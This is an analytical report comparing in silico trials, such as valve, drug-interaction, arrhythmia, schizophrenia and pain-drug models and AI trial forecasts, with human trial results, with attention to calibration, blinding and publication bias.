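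The simulation predicted a significant leak in 23% of patients, compared with 40% in the clinical study. The clinical study had only 50 patients, so its figure is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a significant leak. Doctors had graded leaks by eye on x-ray images, while Verstraeten and colleagues counted a leak as significant if at least 30% of the blood pumped out flowed back. They also used the median of each virtual patient's simulations, which hides patients who leak badly only when the doctor places the valve poorly.

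The average leak in the virtual trial seems to match human results better, at 19% of the blood pumped against 16% in another clinical study. This agreement is closer to calibration than to validation, because Verstraeten and colleagues chose the limit on how far the cylinder could press into the artery wall partly because it gave a realistic range of leaks.

The simulation did find the main anatomical risk factor from the clinical study, though only faintly. The relevant measurement is the angle between the heart's outflow channel and the main artery:

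| | Average angle, little or no leak | Average angle, significant leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real patients | 15.7° | 26.6° |
| 500 virtual patients | 23.4° | 27.3° |

The simulated difference between the groups is in the right direction but only about a third as large as the real one. The virtual patients also had steeper angles, averaging about 24° against 20° in the real patients. Steeper angles go with more leakage, so the virtual cohort should have had more leakage than the real one, which makes its low leak rate harder to explain.

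A company that relied on the 23% figure would have expected far too few patients with significant leaks. The same model might still be useful for comparing two ways of placing a valve in one patient. Deeper placement increased the leak in some virtual patients and reduced it in others, largely depending on the angle. Verstraeten and colleagues report that the effect also varied between patients in clinical studies.

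Other groups have checked valve models against individual patients' results. *AI-Enabled Reduction of Animal Use in Cardiovascular Translational Medicine*, a December 2025 review, cites two 2025 studies, by Catalano and colleagues and by Scuoppo and colleagues. Both applied the V&V 40 standard to models of valve implantation and compared the predictions with clinical endpoints. The review argues that validated simulations can replace some of the animal studies companies use to refine early designs, which would be a narrower role than replacing a human trial.

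Researchers are also linking several models together. *In silico trials of acute ischemic stroke* (2025) starts with virtual patients based on a registry of real stroke patients, then simulates blood flow in the arteries, the supply to the brain tissue, and finally the death of that tissue. The result is the volume of dead tissue, but how well a patient will walk or speak afterwards also depends on where the damage is and how the patient recovers, which blood-flow equations don't cover.

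### What the successes have in common

Most of the successful predictions rest on physical laws that engineers had tested long before anyone applied them to patients. For example, X-rays scatter in a virtual breast by the same rules as in a block of plastic. The diabetes simulator has no such laws for the action of insulin. It relies on mass balance, which requires all glucose to be accounted for, and on decades of experiments that measured how glucose flows.

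The simulations did worst where they depended on processes that are less well understood. The diabetes simulator's serious error was in modelling the body's response to low glucose, which involves several hormones. FD-PASS could compute how much the blood slowed down but needed a threshold derived from 12 patients to predict whether the aneurysm would close.

Researchers could also measure the endpoint, usually soon after the treatment. A glucose sensor gives a reading every few minutes, so an error in the simulator shows up within a day of a patient wearing one. Aneurysms can take years to close, so the FD-PASS comparison depends heavily on the follow-up date chosen. A partial brain model could predict how strongly a pain pathway fires after an edit, and an operator could check that quickly. Whether the emulated person suffers less is a different endpoint that would need its own evidence.

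Human data were plentiful in the best cases. Diabetes researchers kept comparing their simulator with new patients and revised it in 2013 and 2017. FD-PASS drew on hundreds of aneurysm scans and three human studies. For a new type of device, modellers would lack the outcomes needed to calibrate a stand-in endpoint and would have no reason to expect an old threshold to still apply.

VICTRE, FD-PASS and the 2026 valve trial all came after the human results they tried to match. The teams disclosed this, but someone who knows the target can choose a favourable follow-up time or definition without meaning to. Teams are also more likely to publish a match than a failure, so the published cases don't give a reliable success rate. A team could address both problems by publishing its simulated result before the human results are available.

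In the meantime, regulators will have to decide how much weight to give such results. In October 2026 a consortium led by the University of Manchester published a framework for using simulated patients to support regulatory decisions about devices, as reported in The Biotech Times' *Manchester-led team maps path for virtual patients in device regulation* (2026). The university also leads the UK's centre for in silico regulatory science, headed by Frangi. The centre aims to bring simulations into regulators' decisions, according to the government's page on its *Centres of excellence for regulatory science and innovation*. Such guidance can help companies submit better evidence and help regulators ask for it, but the comparisons with patients still have to come from trials and medical records.

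## Virtual predictions of drug effects compared with human results

Simulations of devices can rely on well-tested physical laws to predict much of how a treatment leads to an outcome. Those laws cover little of how a drug works, because it has to enter the blood, reach its target, change how cells behave and then change the course of a disease. Modellers are best at the first step, predicting how much of the drug will be in the blood. They have less evidence for predictions that a drug will cause harm through one known mechanism, and the least for predictions that it will treat a disease.

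### Drug concentrations

A physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) model divides the body into organs connected by blood flow. In an organ that does not break the drug down, the concentration C changes as

V × dC/dt = Q × (C_in − C/K)

where V is the organ's volume, Q is the blood flow through it, C_in is the concentration in the arriving blood, and K is how much more concentrated the drug becomes in the organ than in the blood. The liver and gut need extra terms for the enzymes that break the drug down. Modellers take volumes and blood flows from anatomy and measure many of the drug's properties in the laboratory, which usually leaves only a few values to fit.

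Developers often use these models to predict how a second drug will change a patient's exposure to the first. In *Coproporphyrin I PBPK model in the open systems pharmacology suite*, from July 2026, modellers simulated drugs that block the proteins carrying statins into the liver. Of 30 predicted changes in exposure, 27 were within a factor of two of the human results, as were 29 of 30 predicted changes in peak concentration. However, the modellers had calibrated the strength of the blocking drugs on data from living subjects, so some of this agreement comes from fitting.

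"Within a factor of two" is the usual standard in this field, and it is a lenient one for weak interactions. *Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling of Rosuvastatin to Predict Transporter-Mediated Drug-Drug Interactions* (2021) therefore uses limits devised by Guest and colleagues, which tighten as the interaction gets weaker:

| Observed change in exposure | Predictions that pass the twofold rule | Predictions that pass the stricter limits |
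|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 to 20 times | 5.2 to 19.3 times |
| 1.8 times | 0.9 to 3.6 times | 1.14 to 2.85 times |

In the second row, a model that predicts no interaction (1.0 times) passes the twofold rule. A modeller could therefore get a good score from a useless model by testing it mainly on weak interactions. The statin model performs fairly well, with 25 of its 30 exposure predictions inside the stricter limits. Other studies still use the more lenient twofold rule. *Quantitative prediction of intravenous drug interactions* (2026) accepts anything from half to double the observed value, although it takes the useful precaution of testing on data kept out of the modelling.

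Even good models occasionally have large errors. *Development of an adult whole-body PBPK model of irinotecan and its metabolites*, from May 2026, describes a model of a cancer drug and the substances the body turns it into. Nearly all its predicted drug interactions were within a factor of two of the observed values. The exception was one breakdown product in patients who also took ketoconazole, which blocks the enzyme that makes it. The model correctly predicted that exposure to this product would fall, but the predicted level was 3.8 times too high.

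The FDA has allowed companies to put simulated drug interactions on a label in place of a human study. A well-known example is the blood-cancer drug ibrutinib, approved in 2013. Volunteers who took it with ketoconazole had about 24 times the normal exposure to ibrutinib. For drugs that inhibit the same enzyme less strongly than ketoconazole, the original label relied on simulations, which predicted a rise of roughly six to nine times, and it recommended cutting the dose to 140 mg a day. A later study in patients measured a rise of about three times with erythromycin, one of the simulated inhibitors. The simulations had assumed an empty stomach, so the figures may not be strictly comparable. The label now recommends 280 mg for most patients taking such an inhibitor. The original label erred toward avoiding side effects, but some patients may have received less of the cancer drug than they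 could have taken.

Companies measure drug levels in the blood in almost every early trial, so modellers find out quickly when their predictions of those levels are wrong. Wrong predictions about rare side effects are much harder to detect quickly.

### Dangerous heart rhythms

Some drugs can cause torsade de pointes, a rare and sometimes fatal disturbance of the heartbeat. After each beat, a heart muscle cell resets partly by letting potassium out through a channel called hERG. If a drug blocks that channel, the cell resets late and may fire again at the wrong moment. Regulators' guidelines therefore focus on whether a drug blocks hERG and whether it lengthens the QT interval, the part of a heart tracing that reflects the reset.

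These tests catch most dangerous drugs but also flag many harmless ones. Verapamil, a common heart drug, blocks hERG but also blocks a calcium channel, and the second effect offsets the first. A cell model can combine such effects. Modellers measure how strongly the drug blocks each channel and reduce that channel's current to

share of current left = 1 / (1 + (C / IC₅₀)^h)

where C is the drug's concentration, IC₅₀ is the concentration that blocks half the current, and h sets how steeply the block increases. With h equal to 1, a drug at three times its IC₅₀ leaves a quarter of the current.

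Passini, Britton and colleagues (2017), in *Human In Silico Drug Trials Demonstrate Higher Accuracy than Animal Models*, varied nine currents in a model of a human heart cell. They kept 1,213 versions whose electrical signals resembled recordings from healthy human hearts, so each virtual patient in this trial was a single cell. They simulated 62 drugs at up to 100 times the highest normal concentration in the blood, and called a drug risky if it made any of the 1,213 cells reset abnormally. They then compared the results with a public list of drugs known to cause torsade:

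| Risk in patients | Drugs | Flagged by the simulation | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Possible, or only in some circumstances | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| None known | 25 | 2 | 23 |

The simulation classified 55 of the 62 drugs correctly, or 89%. It was 96% accurate on the 49 drugs with either a known risk or none. An earlier study of 64 drugs in isolated rabbit hearts had an accuracy of 75%.

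Most of this performance depended on the variety of the cells. When Passini and colleagues applied the same rule to one average cell, accuracy on the 62 drugs was only 48%, because many dangerous drugs disturb only cells that already have trouble resetting. The best alternative measure raised this to 77%, still well below the full cohort's accuracy.

The comparison with rabbits is less convincing than the paper's title suggests. Different teams ran the two studies on different lists of drugs, and with samples of this size, a gap of 14 percentage points is only slightly larger than chance could readily explain. Catching all 24 drugs with a known risk is also consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 14%. *Cross clinical-experimental-computational qualification of in silico drug trials* (2022) adds some support by reporting that simulations of another type of human heart cell also predicted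 risk better than rabbit experiments did.

More seriously, Passini and colleagues had no separate set of drugs on which to test their finished method. They acknowledge that the result depends on the highest concentration simulated, because a higher limit catches more dangerous drugs but also flags more safe ones. Modellers who already know which drugs are dangerous can pick the limit, or the measure of danger, that gives the best score. *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology*, an April 2026 review, lists several competing measures, including the net electrical charge moved during a beat, abnormal resetting, and combinations chosen by machine learning. With that much choice, one of them could fit a short list of drugs well by luck.

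The paper's nine authors also graded its predictions. Four of them worked for the drug company Janssen, and a fifth worked for a software firm and helped develop the simulation program. These ties are a good reason to want a test whose rules the developers cannot adjust afterwards, though they do not make the results wrong.

### A frozen model and 16 new drugs

The Comprehensive in Vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA), an initiative backed by the FDA, drug companies and research groups, tested whether a heart-cell model could predict a drug's risk of causing arrhythmia. Experts sorted 28 drugs into high, intermediate and low risk, and assigned 12 to training and 16 to validation. Li, Ridder and colleagues (2018) report in *Assessment of an In Silico Mechanistic Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction* that the modellers adjusted the model using only the 12 training drugs. They chose one measure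 of danger, a score based on the net charge that the main currents carry during a beat, and fixed the two cut-offs between the three risk groups. The team ran the 16 validation drugs only after these choices were made and the steering committee had agreed what would count as good or excellent performance.

The team did this with two sets of laboratory measurements. Skilled operators had made the first set by hand, while an automated system had supplied part of the second. The ranking figures below are probabilities that the model puts a randomly chosen riskier drug above a safer one:

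| | Manual data | Partly automated data |
|---|---|---|
| High or intermediate risk above low risk | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| High risk above all others | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Risk clearly overestimated | Metoprolol | Domperidone |
| Risk clearly underestimated | None | Disopyramide |
| Intermediate risk, but mostly scored as low | Risperidone | Risperidone, clozapine |

The committee's standard for excellent ranking was about 0.9, and the results met it or came very close. Li and colleagues argue that the last row reflects sharp cut-offs on a continuous scale, since the model still ranked risperidone as more dangerous than most low-risk drugs on the manual data. That is reasonable if a company uses the scores to compare drugs, but a screen needs a cut-off, and a company that passed every drug in the low-risk range would have passed risperidone with either set of data.

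Both columns used the same model, so the changes in the clear errors came from the measurements. For example, the manual data probably understated how much metoprolol blocks a sodium current, which made the drug look more dangerous than it is. Drug modellers have to measure what a drug does to each channel, but an operator editing an emulated brain would know exactly which numbers had changed.

Freezing the model prevented the team from adjusting it to fit the validation drugs, and agreeing on the standards beforehand made it harder for FDA scientists to grade generously a model they had helped to build. The test still used drugs whose risks were already known, because the experts needed clinical experience with the drugs to classify them. Sixteen is also a small number of drugs for estimating how often the model would pass a dangerous new one.

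Regulators have since given these models a supporting role. *General Principles for the Validation of Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction Models* (Li, Mirams and colleagues, 2019), with contributors from regulators, companies and universities, extended CiPA's approach to other models. In 2022 regulators added questions and answers to their heart-rhythm guidelines, which the FDA lists among the guidance to use alongside M15. The questions and answers explain how a company can use a validated simulation as further evidence, but hERG and QT tests remain the core of the assessment.

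Holmes, Martinez-Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative assessment of the usability of electromechanical human-based modelling and simulation*, say that regulatory use of such methods is still limited. Their team, from Oxford and the drug company Sanofi, compared a human heart-cell model with rabbit-heart experiments for 37 compounds, looking at both the strength and the timing of the heartbeat. The results agreed at least in direction for 86% of compounds, and for 95% after the researchers added data on two more drug targets that their analysis had identified as important. The higher figure needs confirmation on new compounds. Agreement with rabbit experiments is also useful mainly to a company that wants to stop using rabbits, since rabbit hearts may not respond to drugs as human hearts do.

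These heart-cell models are the closest of the drug models to a partial brain model. Researchers simulate one kind of cell to look for harm to the whole heart. This works because the harm they look for starts with a failure inside the cell that the model can represent. A model of the electrical activity of muscle cells could not have detected the damage that the diet drug fenfluramine did to patients' heart valves.

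### Whether the drug treats the disease

Predicting whether a drug will work also requires a model of the disease. Quantitative systems pharmacology models include one. Researchers using them may understand well how the drug acts on its target but have little data on how that action changes anything a doctor can measure.

The FDA used such a model in 2014 while reviewing a daily injection of parathyroid hormone, which controls calcium, for people who make too little of it. Patients on the drug still lost a lot of calcium in their urine, which can harm the kidneys. Reviewers ran a published model of calcium and bone, which indicated that smaller, more frequent doses or a slow release would reduce the loss. The agency approved the drug but required another trial to test different dosing. A newer drug, palopegteriparatide, releases the hormone steadily through the day, and in its main trial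 patients' average urinary calcium fell into the normal range.

That result supports the prediction, although it came from a different product. The prediction was also not very surprising, because a small 2012 study had already found that patients who received the hormone continuously from a pump lost less calcium. The model was most useful for working out what those findings might mean for the drug under review.

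Virtual prediction failed for hydroxychloroquine as a Covid-19 treatment. In March 2020, researchers in China measured how much of the drug stopped the virus from growing in monkey kidney cells. They then used a PBPK model to find a dose that would produce high enough concentrations in the lungs, and recommended a five-day course. In the British RECOVERY trial, which used higher doses, 27% of hospital patients given hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those on usual care. Even an accurate model of the drug's concentration could not have corrected the mistake of relying on monkey kidney cells, because the virus enters human lung cells by a different route and the drug does not stop it there.

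In the most recent case, researchers combined a partly mechanistic model with machine learning. According to Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026), they simulated VESALIUS-CV, a trial of the cholesterol drug evolocumab, and finalized the model before the trial's results were public. They predicted a hazard ratio of 0.78 for major heart and circulation problems, meaning a rate 22% lower with the drug than with a placebo. The trial found 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.86.

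This is a very close match, but simply reusing an earlier trial's result would have come almost as close. In 2017, a trial of the same drug in more than 27,000 people with existing heart or artery disease found a hazard ratio of 0.80 for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke. That figure also falls well inside the new trial's interval. To show that a simulation adds information, researchers need to compare its prediction with the best guess available without it.

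The team also simulated 22 earlier heart trials, with 24 comparisons between treatments. Yesil Science reports a precision of 0.79, so about one in five of the comparisons that the model predicted would succeed did not. It also reports an F1 score of 0.83, which combines precision with the share of real successes that the model found. When most trials succeed, F1 can be high even without forecasting skill. If 71% of the comparisons had been successes, predicting success every time would also have scored 0.83, though with a lower precision of 0.71.

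Predictions about past trials are also weaker evidence because the team trained its model partly on a database of drug facts, which can include knowledge from the very trials the model is supposed to predict. The VESALIUS-CV forecast avoids this problem if the team fixed the model before the trial's results were announced in November 2025. But the forecast did not appear until August 2026, so outsiders have to rely on the team's word for the timing. The team could easily have made the timing verifiable by publishing the forecast before the results or depositing a dated copy with a third party.

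### Forecasts that nobody publishes

When teams mostly publish their successes, guesswork can look accurate. Suppose 20 teams each forecast one trial by tossing a coin, and 10 are right. If all 10 publish but only 2 of the other 10 do, readers will see 10 correct forecasts out of 12, an apparent accuracy of 83%.

Nobody knows how large this effect is for simulated drug trials. Companies have to register most human trials before they start, so outsiders can count the ones whose results are never reported. Simulated trials don't have to be registered. *In silico clinical trials in drug development: a systematic review* (Chen, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) searched the main American register for studies that began before the end of 2023 and found 48 that involved in silico trials, 19 of them connected to a specific drug.

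Their review also covered 202 published papers. It does not give a success rate, because they excluded papers that only validated the results of earlier simulated trials. But they checked whether other researchers could repeat the work. Of the 76 papers about a specific drug, only 18 provided open-source code, and a fifth made the simulated data public. An independent group would have to rebuild most of these models before testing them.

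### Five correct forecasts out of six

Beasley (2026) reports in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*, published by Reuters in October, that the Danish start-up BioinvestGPT gave the news agency its forecasts for several prominent trials in July, before the results were known. This avoided part of the publication problem. Five of the first six forecasts were correct. The company says its AI simulates human bodies that match a trial's entry criteria, then tests a model of the drug on them.

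| Drug | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran, for a muscular dystrophy | Insignificant benefit | Missed its goal |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | Success | Success |
| Wainua, for a heart disease | Weak benefit | Weak benefit |
| Ziltivekimab, for heart disease | Failure | Failure |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Success |
| Pelacarsen, for heart disease | Success | Failure |

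Some of these results were hard to predict. Novartis had expected del-desiran to reach sales of $5 billion a year, and its shares fell 11% when the trial failed. Other forecasts were made shortly before the results came out. *Novo setback casts doubt on a new way to treat heart disease* (Gardner, 2026) reported ziltivekimab's failure on 31 July, so that forecast was at most a month old.

Six results are too few to estimate the company's accuracy precisely. With five correct out of six, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run accuracy runs from 36% to more than 99%. Someone predicting by coin toss would get at least five of the six right about 11% of the time.

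By the FDA's rough figures, 25 to 30% of drugs move on from phase 3, so predicting failure every time would be right in 70 to 75% of cases. That rule would get at least five out of six forecasts right about half the time. On these particular drugs, it would have scored three, or four if Wainua's weak benefit counts as a failure. BioinvestGPT beat that score by only one or two forecasts. Other estimates put success in phase 3 at more than half, which would make the rule weaker and the company's result somewhat more impressive.

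The Wainua example also shows why forecasts need exact criteria. A "weak" benefit could mean that the trial missed its primary endpoint or that it met the endpoint by a small margin. A forecast such as "the trial will miss its primary endpoint" can be clearly judged right or wrong once the results are known.

The seventh result came on 3 December, when Biogen announced that litifilimab had missed its primary endpoints in two phase 3 trials for systemic lupus, the most common form of the disease. BioinvestGPT had publicly predicted in October that the drug would fail in both. The trials had enrolled more than 1,100 people (Bell, 2026, *Biogen’s closely watched lupus drug delivers mixed results in late-stage trials*). Because they tested the same drug in the same disease, it is fairer to count them as one correct prediction than as two. That brings the total to six correct predictions out of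 seven, with a confidence interval from 42% to more than 99%.

A Biogen executive had told Beasley that AI trained on past data could be prone to predicting failure in lupus, because only two biologic drugs had ever been approved for it. Always guessing failure may therefore have been a hard baseline for the company to beat. BioinvestGPT's explanation was that litifilimab was "suboptimal" for these patients. Biogen reported that patients tended to do better on litifilimab than on the placebo, and that placebo patients did better than those in the earlier phase 2 trial. If the strong placebo results caused the failure, the forecast was right for the wrong reason. Litifilimab succeeded in a third trial, in a form of lupus that affects the skin. A forecast for that trial would have been a better test, because predicting failure for every lupus drug would have got it wrong.

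The company's one wrong prediction was for pelacarsen, which lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol, but did not reduce serious heart attacks and strokes. BioinvestGPT's co-founder said "we got the mechanism wrong", because the model had left out inherited differences in the particle's size. That may be correct, but it is easy to find an explanation once the result is known. The revised model would need to predict other trials before anyone could tell whether the explanation was right.

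The company would need many more forecasts to show convincingly that its method beats a simple rule. If its true accuracy were 85% and the rule's were 70%, the company would need about 64 independent trials for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Forecasts that gave probabilities would help, because when a drug fails, a forecast of "90% likely to fail" should earn more credit than one of "55% likely to fail".

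Some people in the industry already want to act on such predictions. Francisco Beca, the chief medical officer of QuantHealth, another company that simulates trials, asked Beasley whether it is still ethical to expose patients to a trial that will most likely fail. Beca expects the answer to be no within a few years, though he thinks human trials will always be necessary. BioinvestGPT predicts that a Takeda drug will fail in two bowel diseases, but Takeda's head of research doubts that AI is close to making definitive predictions.

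Beca's question is fair, but cancelling a trial because of a forecast would also remove the means of checking that forecast. If companies drop every drug the software rejects, they will learn which drugs it wrongly passed but never which ones it wrongly rejected. They could keep measuring its accuracy by testing a few of the rejected drugs anyway, provided they seemed safe enough.

Nearly all of these forecasts are about whether a drug works, but a screen for brain edits would mainly look for harm. Yesil Science notes that the model used for VESALIUS-CV cannot predict unexpected side effects with no precedent in its data. A new kind of edit would have few or no precedents.

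### Twins that predict only the untreated course

Companies also use the term "digital twin" for a prediction of how a trial participant would do without the new drug, which is much less ambitious than predicting the drug's effect. PROCOVA, a statistical method from the company Unlearn, makes only this kind of prediction. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency issued a positive opinion on it for phase 2 and phase 3 trials that measure a continuous outcome, such as a score or a blood level.

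Unlearn trains a model on patients from the control groups of past trials. When a new trial starts, the model uses each participant's initial measurements to predict that person's outcome on the control treatment. The researchers then randomise people as usual and fit

outcome = a + b × (1 if treated, 0 if not) + c × predicted outcome + error

where b is the estimated effect of the drug. Some people would have got worse whatever they took, and the prediction accounts for part of that difference, so the researchers can estimate b more precisely. If the predictions have a correlation r with the real outcomes, the trial needs about (1 − r²) times as many people. With a correlation of 0.5, a trial that needed 400 participants could manage with 300. The saving is smaller if the researchers already planned to adjust for things like age and severity.

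The estimate of b still comes from comparing real people who took the drug with real people who did not. If the twins predict poorly, c will be close to zero and the trial will gain almost nothing from them, but the result will not be biased in the drug's favour. This is probably why regulators could accept the method without deciding whether its model of the disease was right. A partial brain model used as a screen would lack this protection, because the operator would rely on it to predict the effect of the edit itself.

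## Virtual trials of treatments that act on the brain

Drugs for psychosis, pain and dementia change how the brain works, so simulated trials of these drugs are the closest medicine has come to trying a brain edit on a model first. Modellers have run few such trials, and even fewer in which they predicted the result without already knowing it. Neuroscientists have run more tests of this kind on animals, in which they can switch chosen neurons on or off and compare the effect with a model's prediction.

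### Why outcomes in the brain are harder to predict

Trials of antipsychotic drugs often use the total score on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS) as an endpoint. A psychiatrist interviews a patient with schizophrenia, rates 30 symptoms, such as delusions and social withdrawal, from 1 to 7, and adds up the ratings. Unlike a cholesterol measurement from a blood sample, this score depends on what the patient is willing to describe and how the psychiatrist interprets it.

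Patients also improve on placebos, by 6.4 points in one schizophrenia trial and 14.5 in another. Some of that improvement probably comes from the expectations of patients and psychiatrists, which a model of a few types of neuron leaves out.

The biggest problem is the lack of an agreed theory of how cell activity produces a mood or a delusion. FD-PASS needed a threshold from 12 patients to predict from blood flow whether an aneurysm would close, and psychiatry has no threshold even that good. *Machine learning methods to predict outcomes of pharmacological treatment in psychosis*, a 2023 review, describes a study of 46 patients in their first episode of psychosis. Brain waves, two kinds of brain scan and cognitive tests all failed to predict who would recover on the drug amisulpride. Another study, of 44 patients, found that brain scans predicted improvement on a different drug. Samples this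 small can easily give conflicting results.

### A blinded test of a schizophrenia model

In *Blinded Prospective Evaluation of Computer-Based Mechanistic Schizophrenia Disease Model* (2012), Geerts, Spiros and colleagues predicted the results of trials that they had not seen. Most antipsychotics block a dopamine receptor called D2, but they also act on many other receptors. The model covers 27 drug targets and works in four steps:

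1. Estimate the drug's concentration in the brain from scans that show how much of the D2 receptor it occupies.
2. Use laboratory measurements to calculate how that concentration changes the activity of each receptor.
3. Simulate a type of neuron deep in the brain that receives signals from the cortex, hippocampus and amygdala, and count how often it fires in 21 seconds.
4. Convert the count into an improvement on the PANSS.

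The modellers adjusted ten parameters to fit 43 published results for 24 drugs at various doses. For example, 4 mg of risperidone raised the spike count from 199 to 245, which the model converted into a predicted improvement of 13.4 points. Patients had actually improved by 11.8 points. The first three steps rest on biology, but the conversion from spikes to points comes entirely from past trials.

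The fitted model accounted for 59% of the variation in those results, compared with 18% for D2 occupancy alone. The modellers then predicted the effects of two experimental drugs, JNJ37822681 and ocaperidone. Both had passed their animal tests, and both had been through human trials whose results the modellers could not see. The main predictions were:

| Treatment | PANSS improvement, predicted | Measured | Motor side effects, predicted | Reported |
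|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First trial** | | | | |
| Placebo | 1.7 | 6.4 | 16% | 3% |
| JNJ37822681, 30 mg | 19.4 | 20.2 | 29% | 19% |
| Olanzapine, 15 mg | 23.7 | 22.9 | 23% | 3% |
| **Second trial** | | | | |
| Ocaperidone, 0.4 mg | 15.1 | 23.1 | 23.5% | 44% |
| Olanzapine, 15 mg | 22.1 | 24.9 | 23% | 23.5% |

The model's best result was for JNJ37822681, a drug whose developers had expected it to cause fewer motor side effects, such as stiffness and tremor, because it binds only weakly to D2. The model predicted that it would cause more of these effects than olanzapine, an established drug, and the trial found that it did. The predicted and observed percentages aren't comparable, because the model predicted how many patients would need medicine for the side effects and the trial counted how many reported them.

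However, a simple regression on the drugs' receptor profiles led to the same warning, predicting 45% for JNJ37822681 and 20% for olanzapine. It also fitted the earlier data on motor side effects better than the circuit model did (r² of 0.49 against 0.39). The circuit model was more useful for the PANSS, where the regression's r² was only 0.35.

The model predicted PANSS scores in the first trial very closely, but it overestimated the advantage of JNJ37822681 over placebo, implying 17.7 points when the trial measured 13.8. For ocaperidone, the predicted absolute scores were well off, but the predicted advantage over placebo of 13.7 points was close to the 12.4 measured in a separate placebo-controlled trial. Geerts and colleagues report both comparisons, but a reader can call the prediction for either drug a success by choosing the comparison that fits. They also credit the model with ranking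 JNJ37822681 below olanzapine on the PANSS, although the trial found no statistically significant difference between the two drugs.

The model's most important error was underestimating ocaperidone's motor side effects. It predicted about the same rate as for olanzapine, but the real rate was nearly twice as high. A company that rejected only drugs with a predicted rate clearly above olanzapine's would have wrongly accepted ocaperidone. The modellers suggest that a single-dose brain scan had understated how much of the drug reached the receptors. But when they raised D2 occupancy to 90% in the model, the predicted rate rose only to 32%. They had also relied on measurements from rodent receptors and assumed that the drug had no effect on any receptor for which they lacked data.

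The model was also much worse at predicting akathisia, a distressing inner restlessness that antipsychotics can cause. Geerts and colleagues think akathisia may have more in common with anxiety than with stiffness or tremor, and the model's motor circuit leaves out the pathways that might produce it.

Blinding prevented the modellers from tuning the model to these results, which makes this a better test than most in the field, but it covered only two drugs. Three of the six authors worked for the company that built the model, and two others worked for Johnson & Johnson companies, whose drug was one of the two.

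### Later models of psychosis, movement and memory

Other groups have used circuit models to look for new kinds of drug. *Development of Antipsychotic Medications with Novel Mechanisms of Action* describes a 2013 model of the hippocampus in schizophrenia. The researchers first checked that drugs with no known antipsychotic effect failed in the model, a test they call a "low bar". They then ran 1,500 virtual trials of five drug mechanisms. Surprisingly, the best results came from a drug that would make one type of excitatory signal between neurons fade faster, a hypothesis that a human trial could test.

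*A Humanized Clinically Calibrated Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Model for Hypokinetic Motor Symptoms* applied a similar approach to Parkinson's disease in 2016. The model's developers concede that it omits some relevant biology and that animals may be more complete models, but they argue that a simpler model calibrated on human results is still useful alongside animal tests. Their argument is reasonable for choosing between drugs but weaker for ruling out harm.

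In 2018 Geerts and two colleagues published a model of cognition in Alzheimer's disease that covered verubecestat, a drug that reduces the production of amyloid, the protein that builds up in patients' brains. They predicted that the drug would improve cognition in patients with moderate or high amyloid levels and worsen it in those with low levels. A trial reported in 2019 tested this fairly directly by giving the drug to people with early memory problems and raised amyloid. Those on the higher dose declined slightly faster than those on placebo. The drug acted on amyloid as intended, but the model's link from amyloid to memory was probably wrong for these patients.

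### A pain drug that hit its target

The body makes a molecule called anandamide that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. An enzyme called FAAH breaks it down, so a drug that blocks FAAH raises anandamide levels and might relieve pain. Pfizer developed one, PF-04457845. Certara, which sells modelling software and services, says in its blog post *Can QSP Save Lives?* that the drug gave positive results in six of the 11 rodent models of pain in which researchers tried it.

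*An efficient randomised, placebo-controlled clinical trial* (2012) reports a trial of PF-04457845 in 74 patients with arthritis of the knee. Each patient took either PF-04457845 or the common painkiller naproxen for two weeks, and a placebo for another two. PF-04457845 reduced FAAH activity by more than 96% and substantially raised the levels of four molecules that the enzyme breaks down. Yet average pain scores on the drug differed from those on placebo by only 0.04 points, while naproxen lowered them by 1.13. The naproxen result suggests that the trial could detect pain relief. Pfizer stopped the trial early because success had become so unlikely.

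*A Systems Pharmacology Perspective on the Clinical Development* describes a model that follows PF-04457845 through the body, then calculates how much anandamide builds up and how much of it binds to CB1, the main cannabis receptor in the brain. At a workshop, van der Graaf (2014) presented its predictions for single doses from 0.1 to 40 mg. The model predicted that anandamide would occupy no more than about a quarter of the receptors, even at the highest dose.

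Nobody knew whether that was enough to relieve pain in a human knee. The model ended at the receptor, and the modellers reported gaps in understanding and key risks rather than forecasting success or failure. Certara says they used the model before phase 1, but the paper appeared in 2014, after the drug had failed. If Certara's timing is right, the exercise helped Pfizer identify what it did not know, but could not have predicted that the trial would fail.

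Other FAAH inhibitors failed too. *The endocannabinoid system as a putative target* lists some that did not work for nerve pain, bladder pain or depression in older people. But blocking FAAH does affect the human brain. According to *Alcohol-Endocannabinoid Interactions*, PF-04457845 helped healthy people unlearn fear and reduced withdrawal symptoms in people dependent on cannabis. Someone building a model to predict pain relief would have had no reason to include either effect.

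### BIA 10-2474 and harm outside the target

In January 2016 another FAAH inhibitor, BIA 10-2474, killed a healthy volunteer in a phase 1 trial in Rennes, France. The Portuguese company Bial had tested it on several animal species, and the French regulator had allowed the trial. Mallet, Dubray and Dualé (2016), in *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably*, report that volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg without serious harm. Six volunteers in a group that then took 50 mg every day had serious adverse events after five or six doses.

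At first nobody could rule out that blocking FAAH was itself dangerous, and companies halted their trials of other FAAH inhibitors. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that American and European regulators took nearly 18 months to conclude that the harm was specific to BIA 10-2474. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar injuries. Laboratory studies later found that BIA 10-2474 also blocks several enzymes that PF-04457845 does not. Blocking those enzymes probably disturbed the chemistry of brain cells and killed some of the cells.

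A perfect model of FAAH, anandamide and the CB1 receptor would not have predicted this. BIA 10-2474 and PF-04457845 both block FAAH, so in such a model they differ only in dose and timing, and both appear safe. To predict the difference, modellers would have needed to know which other proteins BIA 10-2474 binds and what happens to a neuron when a drug blocks those proteins for days.

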